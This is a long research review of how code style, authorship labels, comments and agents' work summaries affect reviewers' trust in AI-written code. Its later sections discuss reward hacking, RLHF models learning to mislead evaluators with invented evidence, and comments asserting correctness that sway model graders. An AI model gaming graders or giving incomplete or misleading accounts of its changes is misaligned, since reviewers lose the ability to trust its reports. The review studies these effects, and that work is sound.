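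These gains depend on the names being accurate. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), which is mainly about how models read code, cites earlier research in which misleading cues gave human programmers a false first impression of what a program did. If the agent had kept the name `payable` but quietly changed the calculation so that it no longer subtracted vouchers, the line in the delivery function would still have looked correct.

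Spacing seems to affect how well programmers understand code less than they think. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024) cites two experiments that varied the space between elements of code and found no significant effect on understanding. Yet 26 of the 323 review comments analysed in the paper (8%) were about spacing. Reviewers evidently care about spacing, so it could affect their trust even if it doesn't affect their comprehension.

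### Why faster fault-finding doesn't settle it

Albayrak and Davenport's students and Hofmeister and colleagues' developers all knew they were looking for faults. Hofmeister and colleagues also excluded data from anyone who failed to find a fault after three attempts, so their 19% figure covers only the speed of people who found it. It doesn't measure whether naming affects the chance of missing the fault.

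An ordinary reviewer doesn't know whether the code has a fault and has to decide when to stop looking. Clean code could help a reviewer who is looking for a fault to see it, but it could also make the reviewer quicker to conclude that there isn't one. The fault-finding experiments measure the first effect and mostly remove the second, because people told to find a fault have little reason to stop early when the code seems fine. Alarcon's ratings are relevant to the second effect, but only for code that works.

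Suppose a reviewer who reads a faulty change properly catches the fault 50% of the time if the code is clean and 40% if it is messy (these numbers are invented). If she reads 90% of messy changes properly but only 60% of clean ones, and approves the rest on sight, she catches 36% of the faults in messy code and 30% in clean code. Clean code therefore lowers the share of faults she catches, even though it makes them easier to find when she reads properly. If she reads 80% of the clean changes properly, she catches 40% of their faults, more than in messy code.

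No experiment discussed here reports both sets of numbers. A new experiment could do so by combining the two designs. Participants would choose whether to use each program, as in Alarcon's experiment, and some programs would contain planted faults, as in Albayrak and Davenport's, while others would be sound. Each program would also need a clean and a messy version, so that differences between programs aren't mistaken for effects of style.

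### Code written by AI

The closest recent experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), planted faults in Python code presented as pull requests. It varied whether a label attributed the code to a language model, but it did not vary the code's style. Other work from 2025 and 2026 examines how readable AI-written code is and what developers say about it.

*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that code from language models is broadly comparable to human code in overall readability, though the two have different readability problems. This gives some reason to doubt that AI code is unusually polished. If its readability is about average, reviewers have no special reason to be impressed by it. The comparison does not show whether models' faulty code is less readable than their correct code.

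Some readers find even conventional code hard to read. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), a study of beginners reading model-written code, recorded 14 reports that the code's style was unfamiliar. An idiom that looks like good practice to an experienced Python programmer may confuse a beginner. The beginner may then trust the code less and reject it when it is correct, or may blame themselves for the confusion and accept it when it is wrong.

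Developers connect trust with ease of understanding. One participant in the survey *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025) said their trust "is largely tied to measures of my understanding of the generated code". This is sensible if they have actually understood the code. In the same survey, 80.6% of respondents said they often review generated code, and 2.8% said they never do.

*From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed people about vibe coding, which means building software mostly by prompting a model. Participants moderately agreed that the resulting code can be clean and well structured, but they also indicated that it may look correct while hiding deeper problems. Their answers were similar across levels of programming experience. Reviewers who hold this view can still approve a neat-looking change when they are busy.

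### Redundant code and friendly comments

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents' code and real reviews of it. They asked whether agents write new code for jobs that existing code already does, and whether reviewers mind. For example, an agent at the online shop might write its own function for subtracting vouchers when the project already has one. The duplicate may work perfectly at first, but it can cause problems later if someone changes the rule in one function without knowing about the other.

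To measure this, the researchers used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers (a vector), so that functions with similar meaning get similar vectors. They scored each pull request by its most repetitive new function:

redundancy of a PR = the highest cos(v(f), v(g)) over all new functions f and existing functions g

Here v(f) is the vector for function f, and the cosine is close to 1 when two functions are nearly equivalent. The average was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, a significant difference (p < 0.001). Simple measures such as lines added and code complexity differed little between the two groups.

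These scores come from 617 pull requests in a single project, crewAI. The formula takes a maximum, so a pull request that adds many functions will tend to score higher than one that adds few, even if its functions are no more repetitive on average.

Huang and colleagues then ran reviewers' comments from a broader set of 3,858 pull requests in popular Python projects through a classifier that sorts text into six emotions and "neutral". Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. The paper's summary of "neutral or positive" leaves out the increase in sadness. Huang and colleagues conclude that the surface plausibility of AI code masks its redundancy and that reviewers may become less vigilant.

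That could be true, but the comments are weak evidence for it. People have social reasons to write differently to a machine. A reviewer fed up with a colleague's third careless submission may let it show, but has little reason to be rude to Copilot. A curt instruction to an agent to fix something would probably count as neutral even if the reviewer thought the code was terrible.

The classifier was trained on general English, and the researchers acknowledge that it may misread technical discussion. They also left out comments too long for it to process, which probably excluded some detailed lists of objections. Reviewers who approve without commenting leave nothing to classify, so the most overconfident reviews may be missing from the data.

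Even if the researchers had measured reviewers' sentiment perfectly, their results wouldn't show that it was related to redundancy. They measured redundancy in one project and sentiment across many, and they don't report whether the most repetitive pull requests drew the friendliest comments. Reviewers may also have noticed duplicate code and decided that it wasn't worth delaying the change. Testing whether they missed it would require comparing how often they pointed out duplication in agents' code and in people's code that contained the same amount.

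## Experiments on authorship labels, comments and explanations

Formatting and names are part of the code, but reviewers also read the author label, comments and change description attached to it. In most of the experiments and surveys that tested or asked about an "AI" label, the label made reviewers accept less or made no clear difference. If reviewers deferred to agents because they are machines, the label should have made them accept more.

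### Repairs by a person and by a program

Before language models wrote much code, researchers studied trust in automated program repair, in which a tool edits a faulty program until it passes its tests. Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, showed 51 programmers a series of repairs attributed to either a person or GenProg, a tool that generates many variants of a program and keeps the ones that do best. Only some of the programs had comments in the header.

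The programmers trusted the human repairs more, were more willing to rely on them, and endorsed them for use more often. Header comments made no significant difference on any of these measures. The source of the repairs explained about 22% of the variation in willingness to rely on them, once the other factors were set aside. That willingness fell from 3.09 to 2.58 over the session, and the fall didn't differ significantly between the two sources.

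In their written remarks, the programmers made 90 criticisms of how GenProg's repairs performed and 42 of how the human repairs did. They made 81 criticisms of the transparency of GenProg's repairs, or how understandable the code seemed, and 53 of the human ones. Only 28 remarks, good or bad, were about reputation, and slightly more of the critical ones concerned the human repairs. So people who trusted the tool less mostly gave reasons related to the code.

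Those reasons could be sound, or the label could have influenced how they read the code. Preferring human repairs was a bias only if the two kinds of repair were equally good. To find out whether a label itself has an effect, researchers have to put different labels on the same code.

### The same pull request under different labels

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, tested the effect of authorship labels on reviews of 60 real pull requests (PRs) from GitHub. They showed 37 computer science students each PR beside a photograph of a man, a photograph of a woman, or a computer avatar that stood for an automated repair tool. Each PR had a different label in each of two versions of the experiment, so no student saw the same PR twice. The students lay in a brain scanner and had 25 seconds to accept or reject each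 change, which was under three lines long on average.

| Label | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Woman | 84.36% | 20.8 s |
| Man | 79.68% | 21.7 s |
| Machine | 78.03% | 21.7 s |

The three acceptance rates differed significantly (p < 0.05), though the effect was small. The paper concludes that people were 4% less likely to accept a change with a machine label. That figure compares the machine label with the average of the two human labels, and most of the gap comes from the high acceptance rate for changes attributed to women. The gap between "machine" and "man" is only 1.65 percentage points. If the 1,722 decisions were independent, as the paper's test assumes, the standard error of that gap would be about 2.4 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The students also spent as long on "machine" changes as on "man" changes.

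The students' comments afterwards were much less balanced. In free-text answers, Huang and colleagues counted 23 statements that the changes labelled as the machine's were worse and 8 that they were better, although people had written all the changes. One student found the machine's code "more confusing and harder to read". A label might therefore change how readable the same code seems, which would make it harder to separate the effect of fluency from that of beliefs about the author. The evidence for this is thin, though, because Huang and colleagues asked the students to compare the two kinds of change, which encourages them to find a difference, and each student was comparing different PRs.

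The experiment also can't show whether the label made anyone's judgment worse, because the researchers didn't score the decisions as right or wrong. A lower acceptance rate could mean that reviewers caught more faults or that they rejected more good work. 25 seconds in a scanner also leaves little time for the checking a suspicious reviewer might otherwise do.

### Complexity mattered more than the label

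A larger, more recent experiment did separate right decisions from wrong ones. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a suggested revision. On GitHub, one person can write such a suggestion into the review and another can accept it with one click. The researchers labelled the suggestion as a human's or an AI's, varied the code's complexity, and controlled for whether the suggestion was correct.

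The researchers called accepting an incorrect revision over-compliance, a small-scale form of false acceptance, and rejecting a correct one under-compliance. The label had no statistically supported effect on the decisions. Greater complexity led people to accept incorrect revisions more often, but the researchers found no statistical support for complexity mattering more under one label than the other.

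Finding no effect in a sample of this size doesn't rule out a moderate one. Suppose half the participants saw an incorrect revision, and half of those saw it with an AI label, leaving about 96 people in each group. If they accepted incorrect revisions around half the time, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points, but would usually miss a difference of 5 or 10 points. The result therefore counts against a large label effect in this task.

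The complexity result seems to conflict with the research on fluency. If people trust what is easy to read, complex code should make them more suspicious. But these reviewers were judging someone else's proposed answer, which becomes more attractive when it is harder to work out your own. Singh and colleagues had predicted this, expecting complexity to push reviewers towards rules of thumb and readily available suggestions. A simpler explanation is that people miss more faults in complex code, regardless of how much they trust it. Confidence ratings would help distinguish the two explanations, since someone who has missed a fault should feel surer than someone who has given up looking.

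A reviewer can therefore accept an agent's faulty change because it is so short and clear that checking it seems unnecessary, as the colleague did with the delivery change. A reviewer can also accept a sprawling change because checking it properly would take all afternoon.

### What reviewers say they require

The AI label has a large effect when researchers ask practitioners about it directly. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners matched questions about PRs written by people and PRs generated mainly by AI. 64.9% said they initially trusted the AI-generated ones less, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-generated ones more.

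| Stated judgment or practice | Human-written PR | AI-written PR |
|---|---:|---:|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Own reasoning through critical cases is enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation is enough to approve | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Would block the PR while part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
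| Would approve it and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Simulates difficult logic mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Respondents picked the one criterion that most often satisfies them, so choosing one approval criterion ruled out the others. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the one for explanations, which narrowly misses significance after correction (p = 0.074).

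The answers about tests are consistent with each other. Respondents are more likely to run or inspect an AI's tests and less likely to treat them as enough.

The answers about reasoning are harder to reconcile. Nearly twice as many respondents say they rely on their own reasoning to be satisfied with an AI-written PR as with a human-written one, yet fewer say they mentally simulate the AI-written PR's logic. When they ranked eight review activities by time spent, reasoning about difficult logic had the same average rank for both kinds of PR. Perhaps they reason while running the code, which ranked higher for AI-written PRs, or perhaps the higher standard they report is partly an aspiration.

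These are stated judgments, and the survey's layout encouraged respondents to contrast human and AI PRs. Both versions of each question appeared on the same page, always with the human version first, and the introduction made clear that the survey was about the comparison. Someone who has just said that they trust human PRs and then reads the same question about AI may feel that they ought to give a lower rating. Respondents may also have had different work in mind for each version, such as a familiar colleague's small fix and a stranger's enormous AI-generated PR. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't treat the differences as effects of authorship. They also point out that many respondents gave the same answer to both versions, as 27.6% did when asked how much evidence they require.

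*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found a similar gap when it asked reviewers how willing they were to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed CI. For added tests, 81 respondents rated the AI's change lower than a person's and 39 rated it higher. For refactoring, which restructures code without changing its behaviour, the counts were 146 and 21. Here too the AI question always came second, and it referred specifically to additional human explanation, so the paper treats the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

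Neither survey found a clear link between the gap and experience in reviewing code. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people who had reviewed more AI-written PRs tended to have a smaller trust gap, but the association was weak (ρ = −0.13) and disappeared in one of the other tests.

Most survey respondents say that tests aren't enough, but the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. The interviewees were different people in a different situation, supervising agents that they had set to work themselves. Even so, a reviewer could say in a questionnaire that tests aren't enough and still rely on them when busy, so the survey answers warrant some caution.

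### Does "AI" work as an authority cue?

An authority cue makes people more willing to accept the material it accompanies. The heading "Reputable" had that effect in Alarcon's formatting experiment, but the label "AI" or "machine" mostly hasn't. In the repair experiment, it reduced trust. It had little effect on the students and no supported effect on suggested revisions, and it was associated with lower stated trust in both surveys.

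In at least one exception, cited by Huang and colleagues, Ryan's group found that inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones. Someone who doubts their own ability has more reason to defer to a tool. If labeling a repair as automated raises beginners' trust and lowers experts' trust, an experiment that averages over both groups could find no effect, even though the label affected nearly everyone.

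The meaning of the label has also changed. In 2020 it referred to a repair tool that few programmers had used, while a reviewer in 2026 may have seen hundreds of PRs from a particular agent and can judge a new one by that record. A label that lowered acceptance in 2020 could raise it now, or have different effects for different agents. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 32.3% said that the AI tool's reputation affects their initial trust, but 57.5% named the expertise of the person who prompted it. This suggests that a PR labeled "generated by an agent, prompted by our most senior engineer" could gain more trust from the engineer's expertise than from the use of an agent.

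A label can also change how people check code without changing how often they approve it. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang et al., 2024) compared how developers worked when they did and didn't know that a language model had written the code. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, disclosure increased some kinds of checking and improved some aspects of performance. However, the 28 participants were repairing the code, not deciding whether to merge it. They also couldn't reliably recognise machine-written code without help, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), so a reviewer who wants to treat it differently probably needs the label.

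Labels also have practical limits. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that one PR can combine a person's outline, generated code, generated tests and a person's later repairs, and that a single label on the whole PR hides this mixture. If nearly every change carries the label, reviewers may stop noticing it. The label also shows how someone produced the code but doesn't verify it.

Low initial trust doesn't necessarily protect a reviewer from being swayed by polish. Take the earlier reviewer, whose agent is right 70% of the time and who stops checking at 80% confidence. Suppose the AI label makes her start at 55%, or odds of 1.22. If she still doubles her odds on seeing clean style, as she learned to do with human code, she reaches 71%, which is close to the agent's actual rate. If she doubles them again for a confident summary, she reaches 83% and stops checking. (These numbers are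 invented.) Because she started out wary, it took two cues instead of one to make her stop. To avoid the mistake, she would have to give polish less weight, and starting with less trust doesn't make her do that.

### Comments that help and comments that mislead

Comments had no detectable effect in the repair experiment, but they did in a later one. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers a JavaScript puzzle from LeetCode, a coding practice site. The programmers first worked on it alone for up to ten minutes. Then they saw an AI-generated solution, with or without AI-generated comments, and could use all, part or none of it in their final answer.

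The researchers measured how similar each final answer was to the AI's solution, instead of asking people whether they would use the code. They had predicted that comments would increase adoption and that experts would need them less. Comments did make a significant difference, but the effect didn't depend on the programmer's expertise.

Participants had to try the puzzle first, partly because many people in a pilot test without that step copied the AI's solution without fully understanding the question. The main experiment therefore probably understates how readily people accept code when they haven't thought about the problem, which is often the case for reviewers opening an agent's PR.

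Similarity is an imperfect measure of adoption, because a programmer who had already thought of the same approach would score highly without borrowing anything. Randomly assigning the comments should balance this across the groups. A larger limitation is that the measure doesn't distinguish justified use from mistaken use. Greater adoption would be justified if the comments helped people understand a good solution.

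Several differences might explain why this experiment found an effect and the repair experiment didn't. The repair experiment had under a third as many participants, so it could more easily have missed one. It also put the comments in the header, away from the lines that mattered. Li and colleagues cite research by Nurvitadhi and colleagues in which comments on individual methods (the functions inside a Java class) clearly improved understanding, while comments on the class as a whole didn't. Programmers in the repair experiment were also judging repairs, while those in this one were looking for help with a puzzle they had just attempted.

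A result by Börstler and Paech, which Li and colleagues also cite, is more worrying for code review. It suggests that comments can make code seem more readable whether or not the comments are good. A comment would then give reviewers some of the feeling of understanding without the information. The comment in the delivery change may have had this effect, making the next line feel explained while leaving it unclear which amount counts.

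A comment can also be false. Ferdowsi and colleagues observed a developer who relied on a comment describing something the code didn't do. This is a single case, and measuring how often it happens would require an experiment that varies whether comments are valid separately from whether they are present. Alarcon's group varied validity, along with placement and style, in a 2018 experiment on comments. If reviewers trusted code with false comments as much as code with true ones, comments would be working as a surface cue, while lower trust would mean that reviewers at least sometimes compared the comment with the code.

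When asked what had guided their decisions, the students in the brain-scanning experiment most often named the quality of the comments, whether the description matched the code, how readable the code was, and what it did. These made up 65% of the factors they mentioned. Comment quality and readability can be judged largely from how the code looks. Checking whether the description matches the code requires reading both, and the students had little time for that in 25 seconds.

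### Confidence and explanations

In an older experiment often cited in discussions of overconfidence, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an AI assistant. As Rahman and colleagues summarise it, those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure.

The experiment provides little evidence about how people review an agent's work today. The assistant predates current coding agents, so the error rates are out of date. The participants were also writing code with help, and people may feel differently about code they helped write. The experiment also didn't isolate which part of the assistance raised their confidence, which could have been the look of the code, any explanation that came with it, or simply having a helper.

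Reviewers say they discount explanations from AI. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, respondents ranked eight activities by time spent, with 1 taking the most time. The average rank for understanding a change's purpose from the PR description fell from 2.98 to 4.01. For difficult logic, 52.6% would trust a human author's reasoning, while 15.0% would trust AI output if the tests passed. The two options were worded differently, so the gap doesn't reflect authorship alone. One respondent said, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." A few wrote that explanations had made them less certain.

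But reviewers who spend less time on a description aren't necessarily less influenced by it. It takes a few seconds to read "all tests pass", and a reviewer who skims the rest may remember only that. In the same survey, respondents cited a clear PR description as a reason for initial trust about as often for AI-written PRs as for human-written ones, with no significant difference. Respondents who say they discount an AI's evidence are apparently still influenced by how clearly it is written.

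### Varying only the summary

None of these experiments holds the diff fixed and changes only the agent's summary, which would be the most direct test of how a confident work report affects reviewers. Labels, comments and formatting can all influence a reviewer, but we can't learn from them how the sentence "I added tests and everything passes" affects a reviewer's confidence in the same code.

An experiment on this would need both correct and faulty changes, since a summary that raises approval of everything isn't the same as one that improves judgment. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate these two effects, gives a measure called d′:

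d′ = z(share of correct changes approved) − z(share of incorrect changes approved)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the reviewer is better at telling correct changes from incorrect ones, however lenient she is overall. With invented figures, the outcomes might look like this:

| Version | Correct changes approved | Incorrect changes approved | d′ |
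|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No summary | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| Persuasive summary | 85% | 60% | 0.78 |
| Informative summary | 85% | 40% | 1.29 |

The persuasive summary makes reviewers more lenient but no better at telling correct work from faulty work. The informative summary helps them recognise correct work without making them accept more faulty work.

Reporting only the share of right decisions could hide this. If 700 of 1,000 changes are correct, reviewers make 670 right decisions without a summary and 715 with the persuasive one. The summary appears to help because most changes are correct, but wrongly approved changes rise from 120 to 180. If only half the changes were correct, the summary would reduce right decisions from 650 to 625. The experiment should therefore report approval rates for correct and incorrect changes separately, so that projects could apply them to their own mix.

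Reviewers would also have to rate their confidence before learning whether they were right. A summary inflates confidence if the ratings rise by more than the share of right decisions does. The design of *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) shows that researchers can collect these ratings alongside the other outcomes. It had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of code with planted problems, to study how an automated review affects what reviewers find, how long they take and how confident they are. The experiment proposed here would replace the automated review with the author's own account of the code.

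The experiment would have to vary the summary's length, tone and accuracy separately, since each could affect reviewers' confidence. A longer summary might persuade people because it contains more information or because it looks thorough, so some versions should add length without adding facts. The confident and hedged versions should make the same claims. The summary's accuracy also has to vary independently of whether the code is correct.

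For the delivery change, some reviewers could see the original description, which left out the swap from `payable` to `subtotal`, while others see a version that adds, in the same confident tone, that the €50 is now measured before vouchers are deducted. If more reviewers caught the fault with the second version, the problem would be the omission, not the confident tone. Projects would then do more good by asking agents to list every change in behaviour than by asking them to sound less sure.

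Testing this would take about 385 reviewers for each version, if each reviewer judged one faulty change and researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptances from 40% to 50%. Having each person judge several changes would reduce that number, but reviewers who notice one planted fault may start looking for others. Rahman and colleagues recommend assigning people to different conditions or varying the order, because the fixed order in their own survey weakens it.

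The researchers should also record what reviewers open. If a confident summary raises false acceptances among reviewers who never looked at the tests, it is probably leading them to stop reviewing early. If it raises false acceptances equally among reviewers who read everything, it must be changing how they interpret what they read, and persuading them to read more wouldn't fix that.

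## Training that rewards convincing work

The experiments so far measured how people react to code, but those reactions can also shape the code that models write. Developers train language models partly on scores from people or other models. If the scorers prefer work that looks right, training will produce more of it. An agent's wrong work could then come to look as good as its correct work without anyone intending it.

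### How the loop works

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a task, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on human judgments. Because human scoring is slow and expensive, developers usually train a second model (the reward model) to imitate a batch of these judgments, then use it to score answers. For code, the scorer is often a test suite, and programs that pass the tests are rewarded.

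None of these scorers measures correctness directly. Suppose the delivery change were a training task, and the scorer ran the shop's older tests plus one for an order of exactly €50. A program that compares `payable` with 50 and one that compares `subtotal` with 50 would both pass and get the full reward, so training would make both more likely.

A simplified model shows what this does over time. Suppose each round of training changes the share of each kind of answer according to how often the scorer approves it:

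new share = old share × approval rate / average approval rate

Say the scorer approves 95% of correct answers, 70% of wrong answers that look right and 20% of wrong answers that look wrong. With these invented rates, the mix changes as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong but looks right | Wrong and looks wrong | Share of wrong answers that look right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 50.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 40% |
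| After one round | 70.4% | 20.7% | 8.9% | 70% |
| After two rounds | 80.4% | 17.5% | 2.1% | 89% |

Training cut wrong answers from 50% to under 20%, but most of the errors it removed were ones the scorer could already catch. Convincing errors are nearly as common as before and now make up about nine tenths of the remaining errors, so whether an answer looks right is now a much weaker guide to whether it is right. This shift didn't require the model to learn new ways of making wrong answers convincing.

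*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself, and it doesn't require intent. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies the term to invented references. Readers can't tell an answer that only looks sourced from one that is sourced unless they check the references, which takes a lot of work. The paper distinguishes this from deception, which would require the model to knowingly report something other than what it believes.

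### Testing the loop on human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training that rewards convincing work misleads people by comparing models on two tasks before and after reinforcement learning.

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check its answer against the passage. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model that imitated human judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

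In the programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to algorithmic puzzles from the APPS collection, which averages 34 tests per puzzle. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its puzzle. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each puzzle. They chose this proxy because evaluators in a pilot study relied heavily on simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average. The proxy correlated with evaluators' verdicts (r = 0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (r = 0.63). True correctness correlated less strongly with the verdicts (r = 0.49).

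The evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version had produced each answer. False acceptance in the table is the share of wrong answers that they judged correct, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
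| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

In the programming results, the approval rate rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4. Approving an incorrect program raises both rates, but approving a correct one lowers the error rate. So if correctness stayed the same, practically all of the additional approvals went to incorrect programs.

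These evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less careful checking doesn't explain the result. The error rate rose for nine of the ten programming evaluators, although with so few people the overall rise was barely significant (p = 0.049).

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness, rewarding them only for choosing the right answer or passing every test. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than under the flawed rewards. The programming evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct. In the question task, the explanations were generally unconvincing because the reward depended only on the choice, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. The misleading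 effect therefore seems to come from the gap between the reward and correctness rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method recognised code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing on code from the model they had trained. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* interprets this as the detector failing to carry over to a new task. The model may still have some internal sign that its answer is wrong.

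### The misleading programs were harder to read

After training, the model's incorrect programs fooled more people even though they were messier than the original model's, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. This suggests that fluency was not the main cause of misplaced confidence.

Wen and colleagues examined the evaluators' written explanations. With the original model, evaluators could often follow the program and find the faulty part, or spot a line that would crash on an unusual input. The trained model wrote fewer lines that would crash, and its logic was harder to follow, so evaluators relied on tests instead. In several cases, the trained model's incorrect programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator had written, while the original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first one. One of the trained model's programs that passed an evaluator's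 tests passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The original model's program, which an evaluator had identified as incorrect, passed 58.3%.

Misplaced confidence can therefore grow even as code becomes harder to read. Here it came from code passing the evaluators' own tests, which most programmers would consider better evidence than neat indentation. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that people accept more incorrect revisions when the code is complex, and with the font experiments, in which hard-to-read text didn't make people think better.

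But the programming experiment couldn't have produced polish, because its reward came only from two tests, which give the same score to a clear program and an ugly one. The question-answering reward models scored the arguments themselves, and the trained model's wrong answers became more persuasive. It made up more believable evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through. Which parts of the work become more convincing probably depends on which parts the scorer evaluates. Training with a scorer that evaluates diffs and summaries might well produce tidier diffs and more confident summaries, but this experiment included neither.

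The readability explanation also rests on selected cases and a comparison of the two models' code. Wen and colleagues didn't show evaluators a more readable version of the same incorrect program, so they can't say how many more faults evaluators would have caught in it.

### A failed replication and a weaker effect

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argued that major bugs may account for much of the result. They say these bugs made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

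The original paper's list of training data gives some reason for concern. According to the list, the question-answering model received the question and answer options, and the task-specific reward model received those plus the argument. The passage isn't listed as an input to either model. If the list is complete, the question-answering model had to guess and the reward model couldn't check the evidence, so the setup itself would reward invention. The list may be incomplete, though, because some of the arguments quote the passage. The comparison run shows that the training could improve correctness when the reward was right, but not whether the flawed rewards resembled the ones developers use.

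I therefore consider the sizes of these effects very uncertain. I also think they are a poor guide to current agents, because the models were from 2023, had only about seven billion parameters, and wrote puzzle solutions without reporting on their work.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined whether models learn to exploit weak tests. Zhang trained small models on 250 short Python tasks, scoring one group of models with the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and another with roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per task. A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, so its mistakes don't average out as random scoring errors would.

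Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from one model family that the weak tests rewarded but the larger test suite rejected, and found that about 48% were verifiably wrong. But the share of such programs stayed flat during training in two model families and fell in the third, and untrained models already produced the same wrong programs. On new tasks, models trained with the larger suite finished only 0.20 points ahead of those trained with the weak tests.

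This looks like the simplified model above, in which convincing errors survived without multiplying. It doesn't rule out learned exploitation in larger models or longer training, since Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. Zhang also cites work in which models exploited a scoring rubric more as training went on. Weak tests also occur outside small exercises. An audit that Zhang cites found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it examined in two public code-training benchmarks accept at least one wrong solution.

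Training on tests alone doesn't reward a model for writing a confident work report, because tests don't score the report. Any such reward has to come from a scorer that reads the report, and that scorer is increasingly another model.

### What sways a model grader

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked six language models to judge solutions to beginners' programming-contest problems in five languages. They then changed comments, variable names or unused parts of the code, leaving its behaviour as it was, and asked again. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on Python:

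| Version of the code | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, without comments | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| With a comment asserting that it is correct | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| With meaningless variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| With a comment describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

The comment asserting correctness made the grader more lenient towards correct and incorrect work alike. Its d′, which measures how well a judge tells the two apart, hardly changed (1.36 without the comment and 1.44 with it). A purely persuasive summary would produce the same pattern in a human reviewer. The reason may be that, as *Bias in the Loop* (2026) suggests, a confident justification can sway a judge that skims for conclusions instead of verifying the evidence.

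Replacing meaningful names with random letters made most of the graders' verdicts more favourable, and in a further test on one grader, the effect grew with the length of the names. Hofmeister and colleagues, by contrast, found that developers took longer to find faults when names were less informative. So a model trained to score well with such a grader might just write longer code, which people wouldn't necessarily find easy to read.

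Moon and colleagues also asked a grader to generate test cases before giving its verdict. The correctness comment then raised false acceptance by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but the grader's accuracy on unaltered code fell from 71.6% to 66.75%.

Model graders may also be affected by something like processing fluency. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that model judges systematically underestimated the correctness of human-written code. It suggests that human-written code may seem less "natural" to a model than model-written code. If so, a model grader could favour an agent's changes before reading any summary.

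The graders in Moon and colleagues' study are now old, and stronger ones may be harder to sway, but recent work reports similar problems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) finds that graders give too much credit for idiomatic names, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs. In one case, the grader gave a package 4 out of 5 and a human gave it 2. In a small follow-up, Zhang found that two frontier models were weak at recognising those of their own programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger suite.

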